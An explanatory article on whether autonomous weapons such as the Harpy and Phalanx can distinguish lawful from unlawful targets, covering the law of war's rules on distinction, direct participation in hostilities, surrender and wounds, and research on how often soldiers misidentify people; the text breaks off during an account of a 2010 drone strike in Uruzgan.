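# Can an autonomous weapon judge who is a legitimate target?

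## What does it mean for a weapon to choose its own target?

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, an uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects a target. It is designed to attack radars. According to Sari (2026) in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal study from the University of Exeter, a crew launches the Harpy into an area fixed beforehand, where it searches by itself. When its sensors pick up a radar emission, its software compares the signal with a library of known hostile ones. If the signal matches, the aircraft attacks without a person confirming the strike. At launch the crew knows that the Harpy will attack a radar, but nobody yet knows which one, exactly where it will be, when the strike will come or who will be nearby.

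Weapons of this sort are called autonomous because, once a person has activated them, they select and attack targets without further human intervention. The law of war permits attacks on some people and objects and forbids attacks on others, so somebody has to tell them apart. A soldier with a rifle does this while looking at the target, but the Harpy's crew can do it only in advance and only for a category of target. For more than a decade, lawyers, engineers and diplomats have debated whether a machine can judge the particular target at the time of attack, and for which kinds of target.

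### Where the line runs

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last revised in January 2023. It defines one as a weapon that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that this definition depends on what the human operator does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is. A fairly simple device can therefore meet it, while a very advanced drone may not if a person picks each target.

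*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how a weapon chooses its own target. Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radio signal, and the weapon fires when the measurements fit a "target profile", a generalised description of the thing to attack. A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to be autonomous in this sense, and autonomy in steering or navigation alone does not make it so.

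In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view and contrast it with a "demanding" one that reserves the term for much more intelligent machines. The British Ministry of Defence took the demanding view in 2017, when it defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood object that such a strict definition seems designed to let a government deny having autonomous weapons, whatever weapons it fields. The standard view, by contrast, is so broad that it includes missile interceptors and anti-radar missiles that have existed for decades, and even landmines. The ICRC accepts that result and treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Sari excludes them because a mine only reacts to a footstep or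 a passing vehicle, without applying criteria or comparing candidates. Both positions are defensible, but mines show that a weapon can do very little "selecting" and still strike with no human involved.

The wording is not settled in Washington either. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued the following month that people routinely confuse related terms. This section distinguishes two of them.

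Some guided weapons are sent at a target that a person has already chosen. A cruise missile may fly to fixed coordinates, for example, and an anti-radar missile fired at one particular air-defence radar uses its sensor only to find that radar. The US directive calls such weapons semi-autonomous. But if the operator widens the settings so that the same kind of seeker may lock on to any radar of a given class within a search area, the missile starts to work like a Harpy. Whether a weapon chooses its own target therefore depends largely on how its crew uses it, which makes it difficult to classify weapons by inspecting their hardware.

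The other related category is the decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets while a person decides on the attack. The American programme Project Maven detects and classifies objects in drone video and satellite images for human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references phone, image and location data, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone is at a given address, and then alerts an analyst. Neither system applies force, and a person makes at least one decision between its output and a strike.

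That human decision matters more in some cases than in others. Sari grants that the software sometimes leaves the operator little to do except confirm. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that software which fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as an autonomous weapon. The argument is persuasive where nobody really reviews the output. But the law can require a person who must approve a strike to check the target, and with an autonomous weapon there is no such person at the moment of the strike. That seems reason enough not to count software that needs human approval as an autonomous weapon.

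### How much of the choosing the machine does

In military practice, choosing a target is a long process of narrowing down, which Sari illustrates with NATO's targeting doctrine. Political leaders first decide which sets of targets planners may consider. Intelligence staff then find candidates, locate them and work out what each one does for the enemy. Reviewers check the quality of the intelligence and whether each candidate is a lawful target under the rules of engagement. Commanders then rank the candidates that pass. Finally, the unit about to fire must obtain positive identification, which means confirming by sight, electronic sensors or other means that it is aiming at the target the reviewers approved. For targets that turn up unexpectedly, staff run through the same considerations faster and with less paperwork.

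No fielded weapon does all of this on board. A weapon that did would need something close to the computing power and data of an intelligence headquarters. It would also have to judge how far to trust its sources, which staff have not managed to automate even at headquarters. An autonomous weapon takes over the last steps. People decide that enemy air-defence radars are worth destroying, that they are lawful targets and that a certain signal identifies them. The Harpy then finds a source of that signal and attacks it, with the match serving as approval. It may also have to choose between several matches.

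The weapon chooses its target only in a narrow sense, by selecting which member of a category to hit. This is less than the phrase "killer robot" implies, but it is the step at which a soldier would normally look at the actual target and notice if something was wrong.

### What the law asks of any attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Customary international law binds countries that never ratified the protocol, including the United States, to largely the same rules.

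The first rule is distinction (Article 48), which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Combatants are, roughly, the members of a party's armed forces other than medical and religious staff (Article 43). Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, and a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. This definition is hard for a machine to apply because civilians share no feature that a sensor could detect. In civil wars, where rebels have no formal combatant status, lawyers tend to speak of "fighters" instead of combatants.

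Whether someone is a legitimate target depends on what they do and what happens to them, as well as on whether they are a civilian or a fighter. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection for as long as they do so (Article 51(3)). Fighters gain protection once they are *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"), meaning captured, surrendering, or too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves (Article 41). The ICRC notes that this can happen within seconds.

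Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". All other objects are civilian.

Even a lawful target may be off limits at a given moment. The rule of proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) forbids an attack if the attacker should expect harm to civilians and civilian objects that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The precautions in Article 57 require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or protected, or if the expected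 harm turns out to be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military factors.

All of this assumes a particular target at a particular time, so it is unclear when the Harpy's crew should verify the target. The ICRC says they should verify at activation, because that is the last point at which a human decides anything. The user must then be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period, would be lawful, allowing for any change the user could reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks this is possible only if the user tightly limits what the weapon may attack, where and for how long.

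Sari disagrees about the timing. Sari argues that the duty to verify concerns the actual person or object under attack, which nobody has identified at launch. The duty must therefore continue after launch, and the machine must carry out part of it. Proportionality is affected too, since an attacker cannot weigh the harm around a target before knowing what the target is. Sari and the ICRC share a starting point, the gap between launch and strike. The ICRC wants users to keep that gap so small that an assessment made at launch still holds at the strike. Sari accepts that the machine does some of the verifying, so how well it verifies matters a great deal.

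### Military by nature, military by use

The reliability of a judgment made at launch depends heavily on the kind of object being targeted. Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars are military by nature, and those that contribute to the enemy's war effort today will almost certainly do so tomorrow. Other objects are civilian but become military objectives for a while. The ICRC's examples are a hotel where troops are staying, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross and a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target while it serves that purpose, but not after it returns to civilian use, even though it looks the same.

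In such cases, an object's legal status changes quickly, so a judgment made at launch becomes outdated. The object's appearance also says little about its status, so giving the weapon a description of the object cannot correct the judgment. The ICRC compares a weapon triggered by the sound, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to set off, with one meant for the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Families fleeing the fighting may be driving the same kind of truck. Under the Protocol, objects that normally serve civilian purposes must also be presumed civilian in case of doubt (Article 52(3)).

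On this basis, the ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, though it claims only that the risk is lower with such targets. A radar on the roof of an apartment block is still military by nature, but the proportionality assessment must include the people in the building, and the Harpy's signal library contains no information about them.

### What such weapons do today

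The best-known autonomous weapon in service is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed to protect ships from incoming missiles and aircraft. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. Once a crew switches it to automatic, the Phalanx searches for, detects, evaluates and tracks threats, fires at them, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input. The Dutch Goalkeeper is a similar shipboard system, and the German MANTIS defends against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Not everyone calls these systems autonomous. In 2018 the United Kingdom argued that the Phalanx only detects what its controller has specified and does not use its own reasoning to select a target.

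People settle whether the Phalanx's targets are lawful when they decide what the gun may shoot at and when to turn it on. An enemy missile is a military objective by nature, it carries no one, and there are few civilians in the air close to a warship under attack. The gun's record of several decades is therefore not evidence that machines can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Present practice, as the ICRC describes it, mostly follows the same pattern. Militaries typically aim autonomous weapons at missiles, radars or warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of the weapons stay fixed in one place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them and can step in. Mines are the main exception, and their toll on civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

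The pattern is changing, as AI spreads in targeting and work continues on swarms. The ICRC lists both developments, along with loitering munitions that search for targets, whereas older systems waited for an attack. Sari expects autonomous targeting of more kinds of object in more kinds of place, because machine learning can process several streams of sensor data at once and recognise things in less orderly surroundings. People may already have been among the targets. A United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions, which it credited with a true "fire, forget and find" capability, were used against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020. Sari is cautious about how much the weapons did on their own there, and the panel's account leaves this unclear. Governments have not agreed on any binding limits. Talks at the United Nations in November 2026 produced only an agreement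 to keep talking, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### Perceiving, recognising, judging

In 2020, the legal scholar Elliot Winter proposed dividing the task of telling targets apart into observation, recognition and judgment. Observation means detecting that something is there, for example from an echo on a radar screen or a warm patch in an infrared image. Recognition means working out what it is, such as a missile, a truck or a man with a rifle. Judgment means deciding whether the law allows an attack on it at that time and place.

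For the Phalanx, recognizing an object almost settles whether it is a lawful target. A fast object on a collision course with the ship is very probably a missile, which is a lawful target. Recognizing the requisitioned truck does not settle the question. The camera may show the truck clearly and the software may correctly name the exact model, but neither establishes who is inside or why. Better cameras and classifiers improve the first two steps, but they help with the third, judgment, only to the extent that the answer shows in something a sensor can measure.

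Whether a person is a legitimate target often isn't visible, or is visible only to someone who knows what has been going on. The ICRC describes two soldiers, one laying down his weapon to surrender and one about to raise his to his shoulder and fire. The two movements could look much alike in sensor data, but the law protects the first soldier and allows an attack on the second.

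## What do soldiers weigh when they decide whether a person may be attacked?

Under the law of war, a soldier may attack a person because of their status or their conduct. Members of the enemy's armed forces, and people who fight for an organised armed group such as a rebel army, may be attacked because of their status. Civilians may be attacked because of their conduct, but only while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. The soldier must not attack anyone who is *hors de combat*, which means out of the fight because of surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. Status settles most cases when the enemy wears a uniform, but conduct matters more in wars where fighters dress like civilians.

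### Who counts as a fighter

Members of a regular army are lawful targets whatever they are doing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) gives the examples of soldiers queuing for a meal, relaxing or sleeping. The reasoning is that an army can give any member a combat role at any moment. An instruction card for the US 101st Airborne Division in Iraq in 2003 told troops to shoot an enemy soldier even if he was unarmed and only stared at them.

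Membership in an armed group is harder to judge, because many groups have no uniforms and people become attached to them through conviction, coercion or clan ties. The ICRC's 2009 *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* proposes that, for targeting purposes, a person belongs to an armed group only if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts. Someone the group has recruited, trained and equipped to fight qualifies even before their first attack. Recruiters, financiers, propagandists, and people who smuggle or repair weapons away from any specific operation remain civilians, even if they travel with the group.

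The US Department of Defense counts more people as members of an armed group than the ICRC does, including those whose jobs for the group resemble combat support or combat service support in a state's army. An army cook, for example, is a lawful target as a member of the armed forces. The ICRC would count a rebel group's cook as a civilian, whereas under the American criteria the cooking could be evidence of membership. The American approach treats state forces and rebel groups more alike, but it allows attacks on more people who never fight.

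The Department of Defense and the ICRC also differ over how a member leaves an armed group. The Department expects former members to show the other side clearly that they have quit. The ICRC accepts behaviour as evidence, such as moving away from the group for good and returning to civilian life, and presumes that a person is protected from attack when there is doubt.

### Three tests for what a civilian is doing

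For everyone else, soldiers consider whether the person is taking a direct part in hostilities, a phrase that the treaties do not define. The ICRC says a specific act must pass three tests to count as direct participation.

To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity or, failing that, to kill or injure people or destroy objects that are protected from attack. The harm does not have to occur, and military harm has no minimum size. Tapping the high command's telephones or clearing the enemy's mines is enough, but refusing to work as an informer is not.

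Direct causation requires that the act cause the harm in one step, or be an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does. The ICRC added the second option because modern operations involve many people. In a drone strike, one person may mark the target, another relay orders and another control the missile, and all of them participate directly. The act doesn't have to be indispensable, so one of several lookouts in an ambush participates directly even if the others could have managed alone. Being indispensable isn't enough either. An army cannot fight without food or money, but the people who provide them participate only indirectly. The act can also be far from the harm in time or space, so someone who lays a mine causes the harm directly even if the mine explodes a week later.

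To have a belligerent nexus, an act must be designed to support one side in the conflict by harming the other. Refugees who crowd a road may badly delay an army, but their act has no belligerent nexus because they are only fleeing. If villagers block the same road so that insurgents can escape, their act does have one. Civilians who shoot at soldiers to stop them looting or raping do not lose protection from attack, because they are defending themselves against unlawful violence.

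The ICRC based this test on the purpose of the act, as far as circumstances reveal it, and not on the person's state of mind. Its experts agreed almost unanimously that nobody can reliably determine a civilian's motives when making a split-second decision. A person who is forced to fight can therefore lose protection. State of mind matters only in rare cases, such as when a driver does not know that his vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb.

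The United States has not accepted significant parts of this guidance. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's scheme with the American one, which the title fairly describes. The Department of Defense lists considerations that may be relevant, but an act need not satisfy all of them. They include how much harm the act does, how close it is to the fighting, what it is for, how much it matters to the war effort and whether armed forces traditionally do such work.

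The two approaches often agree. Both treat a civilian who plants a bomb as a target, but not one who works in a distant munitions factory. They differ over people such as bomb-makers. The ICRC regards assembling a bomb in a workshop as building up capacity, which it counts as indirect participation, although its experts were split. The Department of Defense counts assembly as direct participation if it happens close to the bomb's use in time or place. Its manual also quotes a 1989 US Army memorandum according to which the civilian staff of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have been legitimate targets because their work was so important. The ICRC generally treats weapons research as indirect participation, but some of its experts had doubts about the Manhattan Project.

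### When does protection return?

The treaty wording, "for such time" as civilians take a direct part in hostilities, leaves room for dispute about when that time begins and ends. The ICRC counts preparing for a specific attack, travelling to it and returning from it as taking part. Once civilians have stopped, for example by hiding their weapons and going back to other activities, they are protected from attack until they take part again, even if they have done so several times before. Critics call this a revolving door. The ICRC accepts the label but defends the rule, arguing that past participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next.

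The Department of Defense rejects the "revolving door", the idea that civilians who fight repeatedly regain protection between attacks. It objects that a "farmer by day, guerilla by night" would then be better protected than a soldier, whom the enemy may attack in his sleep. In its view, someone who repeatedly takes part in hostilities may be attacked even between those occasions, while someone who took part once and will not do so again regains protection. In practice, the Department and the ICRC differ less than their rhetoric suggests, because the ICRC also allows attacks at any time on people with a continuous combat function. They mainly disagree about civilians who fight repeatedly without belonging to a group, and about how much evidence an attacker needs that someone belongs to one.

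Israel's Supreme Court faced this question in a case about the government's policy of killing members of Palestinian armed groups. According to the petitioners, the policy had killed close to 300 members by the end of 2005, along with about 150 civilians who were near them. The government asked the court to recognise a third category besides combatants and civilians, "unlawful combatants", whom it could attack like soldiers but who would not have the right to prisoner-of-war status. Barak (2006) declined in the leading opinion in *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*. He held that under existing law the members were civilians who lost protection only while they took a direct part in hostilities, and he rejected the government's argument that this time limit was not part of customary law.

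Yet the court interpreted the time limit loosely. It held, in a passage the ICRC quotes, that someone who has joined such an organisation and commits a chain of attacks remains a target during the short rests between them, because the rests are preparation for the next attack. It also held that those who plan an attack or send the attacker take a direct part in hostilities. A civilian who took part once or sporadically and then detached himself is protected. The court saw no alternative to examining each case that falls in between, and the Department of Defense quotes its words alongside its own advice on difficult cases. The judges wanted the military to examine each case before an attack and an independent investigation to follow. The military can do this for a planned strike, but a patrol that comes across a stranger on a road has no time for the prior examination.

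### Four people, test by test

In the following cases, the person does not belong to any armed force or group. If he did, that membership alone would make him a target, and soldiers would not need to apply any of the tests.

If a man digging beside a road at night is burying a bomb on a route that army patrols use, his act passes all three tests. The bomb is likely to kill soldiers, planting it is one causal step from the explosion, and its purpose is to help the other side. If he is repairing an irrigation channel, the act fails the first test because it causes no harm. If the bomb is meant for a neighbour in a private feud, the act may well pass the tests of harm and causation, but it lacks a belligerent nexus and is a matter for the police. Once a man who planted a bomb for the patrols has gone home and put his tools away, the ICRC would treat him as protected from attack again, whereas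 the United States would ask whether he has done this before and is likely to continue.

A civilian driving ammunition to the front is a clearer case, at least if the destination is known. The ICRC considers delivery to an active firing position almost certainly direct participation, because it is part of the ongoing combat. Driving the same load from a factory to a port does not meet the causation requirement, because nobody has yet assigned the ammunition to a particular operation and the harm is too many steps away. The cargo and the recipient usually make the nexus plain, unless the driver does not know what he is carrying.

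In a similar case, a US military commission found that Salim Hamdan had directly participated in hostilities by driving two surface-to-air missiles near ongoing fighting in Afghanistan. It relied on the cargo, his direction of travel and his past deliveries to Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters. A higher court later reversed the decision on other grounds. Even when a driver is protected from attack, the truck remains a military objective because of its load. An attacker may still strike it, but must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm in the proportionality assessment.

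Suppose next that a civilian sees an attack drone and reports it through a phone app. If an air-defence crew uses the report to shoot the drone down, the threshold is met, because losing a drone harms the enemy's operations. Causation is met too, because passing targeting information to forces that are about to fire is an integral part of their operation. The Department of Defense lists members of a ground observer corps as direct participants. But if the app only tells neighbours to take shelter, or collects sightings for later study, the report has no link to any specific operation. The nexus depends on what the app is for, and perhaps on where the drone is heading. A person who reports a drone on its way to an apartment block could argue that they were defending others against an unlawful attack.

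The time limit matters a great deal here because sending a report takes seconds and requires no journey. On the ICRC's view, the sender regains civilian protection almost at once, normally before an enemy could respond. On the American view, someone who reports drones every night might be engaged in a continuing pattern and so have no protection between reports.

The causation test can also be hard to apply to digital participation. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) describes a civilian who gives a system of AI agents a broad goal and leaves it to choose and carry out cyberattacks. Several machine decisions then separate the civilian's act from the harm, and no other people are carrying out a joint operation that the act could be part of. Saito and colleagues conclude that the ICRC's scheme would class this civilian as an indirect participant,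 like a weapons researcher, which they regard as contrary to the scheme's purpose. The drone report doesn't raise this problem as long as a human crew acts on it.

Finally, suppose someone steals rifles from an army base. The theft directly weakens the army, so it meets the harm and causation tests whoever receives the rifles, and only the nexus is in doubt. The ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons uses this example. It says that a thief who steals for personal gain remains protected, while one who steals to help the enemy can be targeted during the theft. A thief hired by the enemy could fit either description. Because the nexus depends on the purpose of the act and not on private motives, stealing to order for the enemy should count as direct participation even if the thief cares only about the money. A guard who catches an ordinary thief may still use force, but only under the stricter standards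 of law enforcement or self-defence.

The facts that decide these cases differ greatly in how visible they are:

| Person | Facts that would change the answer | What a sensor could record | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man digging at night | What he buries, whom it is meant for, whether he has finished | A warm figure, digging movements, perhaps an object or wire before he covers it | The contents of the hole, the intended victim |
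| Ammunition driver | Cargo, destination, whether the driver knows the load | Route, speed, unloading at a gun position | A covered load, an unfinished journey's destination, the driver's knowledge |
| Drone reporter | Who receives the report and what they do with it | A person holding up a phone, a radio transmission | The app in use and the recipient, unless someone intercepts the data |
| Weapons thief | Who is to receive the weapons | A person leaving a base with rifles | The arrangement with the buyer |

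Harm and causation often leave physical traces, but these sometimes appear too late to be useful. Establishing the nexus usually requires other knowledge, such as an informant's tip, an intercepted call or familiarity with local farming. A soldier on the spot may also lack that knowledge, but can sometimes get it by waiting, asking or calling out.

### Surrender and wounds

The Department of Defense considers people *hors de combat*, and therefore protected from attack, if they have been captured, are surrendering, are badly wounded or sick, have been incapacitated by shipwreck, or are parachuting from an aircraft in distress. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape.

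Surrender depends on communication, but there is no single agreed sign for it. Even the white flag is ambiguous. The ICRC reports that states including Belgium, Cameroon, the Dominican Republic and France understand it as surrender, while others, including Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States, understand it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier who raises one to surrender may therefore face an opponent who thinks he wants to talk. Soldiers resolve the ambiguity from whatever else they can see, such as whether the person with the flag has dropped his weapon, whether his hands are empty, and whether the men beside him are still firing.

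An incapacitated soldier doesn't have to signal anything to be protected from attack, which makes incapacity harder to recognise in some ways. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, wave his arms incoherently in pain or crawl towards the enemy in search of a medic. From a distance, the unconscious soldier could look like a sniper lying still, and the crawling one could look like an attacker. Being wounded is also not enough for protection, since a soldier who has been hit in the leg and keeps shooting remains a target.

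A person can gain or lose protection from attack within a single exchange of fire. A fighter may be a lawful target when the first shot is fired and a protected casualty by the second, because the first wounded him. If he then reaches for a grenade, he loses that protection. A soldier therefore has to keep judging whether the fighter may be attacked for as long as the attack lasts, and the ICRC doubts that a machine could do this reliably.

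### How the law becomes a set of cues

Commanders give soldiers rules of engagement, which are orders that set out when they may use force. These rules replace much of the legal analysis with things to look for, so soldiers under fire do not work through three tests.

Under American rules, the status route requires a declaration that a force is hostile, which only certain officials may make. Troops may then attack that force's members on identifying them, without waiting for threatening behaviour. Against everyone else, troops may use necessary and proportionate force in self-defence when they see a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is roughly an attack or other use of force, and hostile intent is the threat of an imminent one. The 2003 card for Iraq includes an example in which a unit comes under fire and notices a young civilian woman who seems to be pointing out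 where other American troops are hiding. Enemy fire then falls on those positions. The card's instruction is to shoot. The sequence of events lets the unit interpret her gesture, which on its own could mean many things.

These cues do not match the law exactly. The Department of Defense acknowledges that supplying ammunition close to the fighting can be direct participation in hostilities without being a hostile act or showing hostile intent. Self-defence rules may therefore not authorise a patrol to shoot a driver whom the law would allow it to attack. US forces have used specific rules of engagement to authorise offensive operations against such people. Self-defence rules also apply outside armed conflict, where nobody is participating in hostilities. The ICRC's experts pointed out that "hostile intent" is not a term of the law of war, and generally thought it unhelpful, confusing or even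 dangerous to define direct participation by it.

Troops reacting to something in front of them can take a hostile act as a cue. Forces planning an attack have more time and can study a person's "pattern of life", the routine of movements, visits and contacts that surveillance reveals over days or weeks, to infer the person's function in an armed group. This surveillance can reveal several of the Department of Defense's signs of membership, such as entering a group's safe houses, using its clandestine routes and travelling with its members in remote areas.

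The manual supports those signs largely with American court cases about detainees. The judges in those cases were deciding whether the government could keep holding a man, and they could consider documents as well as the circumstances of his capture. An analyst watching someone enter a compound has less evidence, and a mistake may kill that person. The Department of Defense itself warns that the standards for detaining people and for attacking them often differ significantly.

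The weakness is greatest in "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men whose behaviour fits a profile of militant activity but whose identities the attacker does not know. Article 36, a British weapons campaign group, argues that such profiles do not match the legal categories closely enough and put civilian men of military age at particular risk. It also argues that seeing a firearm is not enough to make its holder a target, even combined with clothing, gestures and location. Under the ICRC's tests, that is right for civilians, who may carry a rifle in a war zone to guard a house or a flock. Soldiers may recognise such a guard if they know the area, but may otherwise take him for a fighter.

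## How often do soldiers get it wrong?

Armies record attacks that kill civilians, but not the many occasions when a soldier considered firing and decided against it, so nobody can calculate how often soldiers misjudge the people in front of them. Researchers have instead measured how much civilian harm comes from mistaken identity, and how often people shoot the wrong target in experiments.

### Mistaken identity in war

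Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, found that US forces in Afghanistan often attacked civilians they had mistaken for the enemy. CNA (2018) attributes about half of all civilian casualties that US forces caused there to such misidentification. The US military used to assume that the civilians it killed were mostly bystanders, hit when troops attacked a real enemy nearby.

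Lewis's team reconstructs each incident from operational records, investigation reports, press accounts and information from outside groups. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, put the total at about 2,000 incidents over several wars, so the Afghan figure is based on only some of them. They divide misidentification into misperception, where troops misread someone's appearance or behaviour, and misassociation, where they attach correct information to the wrong person, as when a drone crew loses a fighter's vehicle in traffic and mistakenly follows someone else's.

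In May 2011, American soldiers at a mountain post in Kunar province had come under attack every day for a week when they saw four people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack. The people were girls cutting grass with sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The attack killed one girl and wounded four others, all aged between 6 and 17.

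Like the Kunar attack, many of these errors began as self-defence. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for the US Joint Staff, says that misidentification often happened when troops fired at someone who seemed to show hostile intent. In Iraq, such incidents at checkpoints and around convoys caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. Drivers often missed the troops' warnings in dusty conditions or misunderstood them, and some took a green warning laser as a signal to go.

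The air war against Islamic State (ISIS) produced very different figures. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) analysed 1,311 confidential military assessments for the New York Times. The military accepted that a strike had probably harmed civilians in 216 of them, and it recorded misidentification in only 4% of cases. At the casualty sites the newspaper visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

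The military's figure is almost certainly too low. Its assessors interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases, and aerial video gives little evidence of who the dead were. Lewis had warned that the military would undercount misidentifications when it had few troops on the ground. The Intercept (2020) also reported that only 16% of 228 earlier US investigations from Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria included a site inspection. The newspaper's 17% is rough too, because its reporters reached only some of the sites.

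At those sites, failure to notice civilians accounted for nearly three-quarters of the casualties, more than mistaken identity did. A weapon better at recognising its target would not prevent these casualties unless it also looked for other people nearby.

Soldiers misidentify even their own side, even though it wears uniforms and reports its positions. During the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17%.

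### Shoot or hold fire?

In experiments, researchers can count correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021), in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, tested 24 American soldiers and marines armed with non-lethal ammunition. Each cleared a building that contained an armed attacker and two unarmed role players, one aggressive and one passive. All 24 shot the attacker, but seven also shot at least one of the unarmed people. After a close-combat course, none shot an unarmed person. The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the course.

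During the course, pairs of men fired painful rounds at each other at close range, and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose about sixfold. Afterwards they badly underestimated how long the exercise had lasted and how many rounds had hit them. Men whose cortisol had risen more underestimated by more, as did the seven who had shot an unarmed person. Biggs and colleagues calculate that an underestimate one standard deviation larger went with 93 times the odds of having shot an unarmed person. But because only seven men had done so, the confidence interval runs from below 2 to above 5,000, and the size of the effect is unknown.

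In an earlier experiment, Biggs, Cain and Mitroff had volunteers play a shooting game in which civilians appeared among the targets (*Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, 2015). People with poor attention and weak control over their responses shot more civilians, but a general tendency to act hastily made no difference. Some volunteers then spent three one-hour sessions practising how to withhold a response, while a control group practised visual search. The training in withholding responses reduced the number of civilians shot.

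Results from a game may not carry over to a battlefield. In *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues point out that earlier studies used untrained people, simulated weapons or both. The same limits apply to *Heart rate of fire* (2024), in which Biggs, Jensen and Kelly put 18 community volunteers through a US Marine Corps simulator. The volunteers shot at a harmless person in 74 of the 409 scenarios that contained one (18%).

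Fatigue seems to damage judgment more than aim. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* (Head, Tenan and colleagues, 2017), 20 infantry soldiers fired live rounds at pop-up silhouettes and were told to shoot only when white lines on the target formed a T. Their rate of decision errors was 32% after a 49-minute documentary about trains and 48% after a tiring computer task of the same length, but their shots were equally accurate. The review *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers* summarises a study of 15 soldiers in which one night with two hours' sleep increased errors in telling friend from foe, but did not affect how accurately the soldiers hit foes.

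The clearest evidence on the effect of expectation comes from the police. In Taylor's *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, 306 serving officers answered a simulated call and all saw a man make the same quick movement to pull a phone from his pocket. Forensic's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force* reports that 28% of officers shot him when they had no information about what he was holding. The share rose to 62% when the dispatcher had said that he appeared to be holding a gun, and fell to 6% when the dispatcher had mentioned a phone.

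Training does not always reduce errors. In another police experiment, *A Reasonable Officer*, 28% of participants made at least one lethal-force error. Officers with more training and longer service were more likely to shoot a man who was threatening only himself with a knife.

None of these percentages can be used as the human error rate in war. Head and colleagues showed each silhouette for only 0.6 seconds and made 80% of them targets that participants were meant to shoot, which builds a habit of firing. A patrol in a market has longer to look and meets far fewer people it is allowed to attack. The experiments are better evidence of what makes errors more likely, and official investigations have found the same influences.

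### Three attacks

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on the airliner. The crew knew that Iran had F-14 fighters at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered data from the ship's Aegis combat system, which had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code.

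One of the crew's operators wrongly reported that the airliner was sending a military code, probably because his equipment was still pointed at the airport and had picked up another aircraft there. Once the crew believed that an F-14 was coming, an officer called out falling altitudes even though the airliner was climbing. The captain had only minutes to decide and relied on these reports. Fogarty's report concluded that crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected, and called this "scenario fulfillment".

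In Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010, a US special forces team and its Afghan partners had intelligence that the enemy was about to attack. A Predator drone spotted two vehicles driving towards them. Over the next three and a half hours a third vehicle joined, the convoy changed direction several times, and the passengers got out to pray. The Predator crew and the ground force inferred that fighters were manoeuvring for an attack, even though the vehicles had by then moved about 12 kilometres away.

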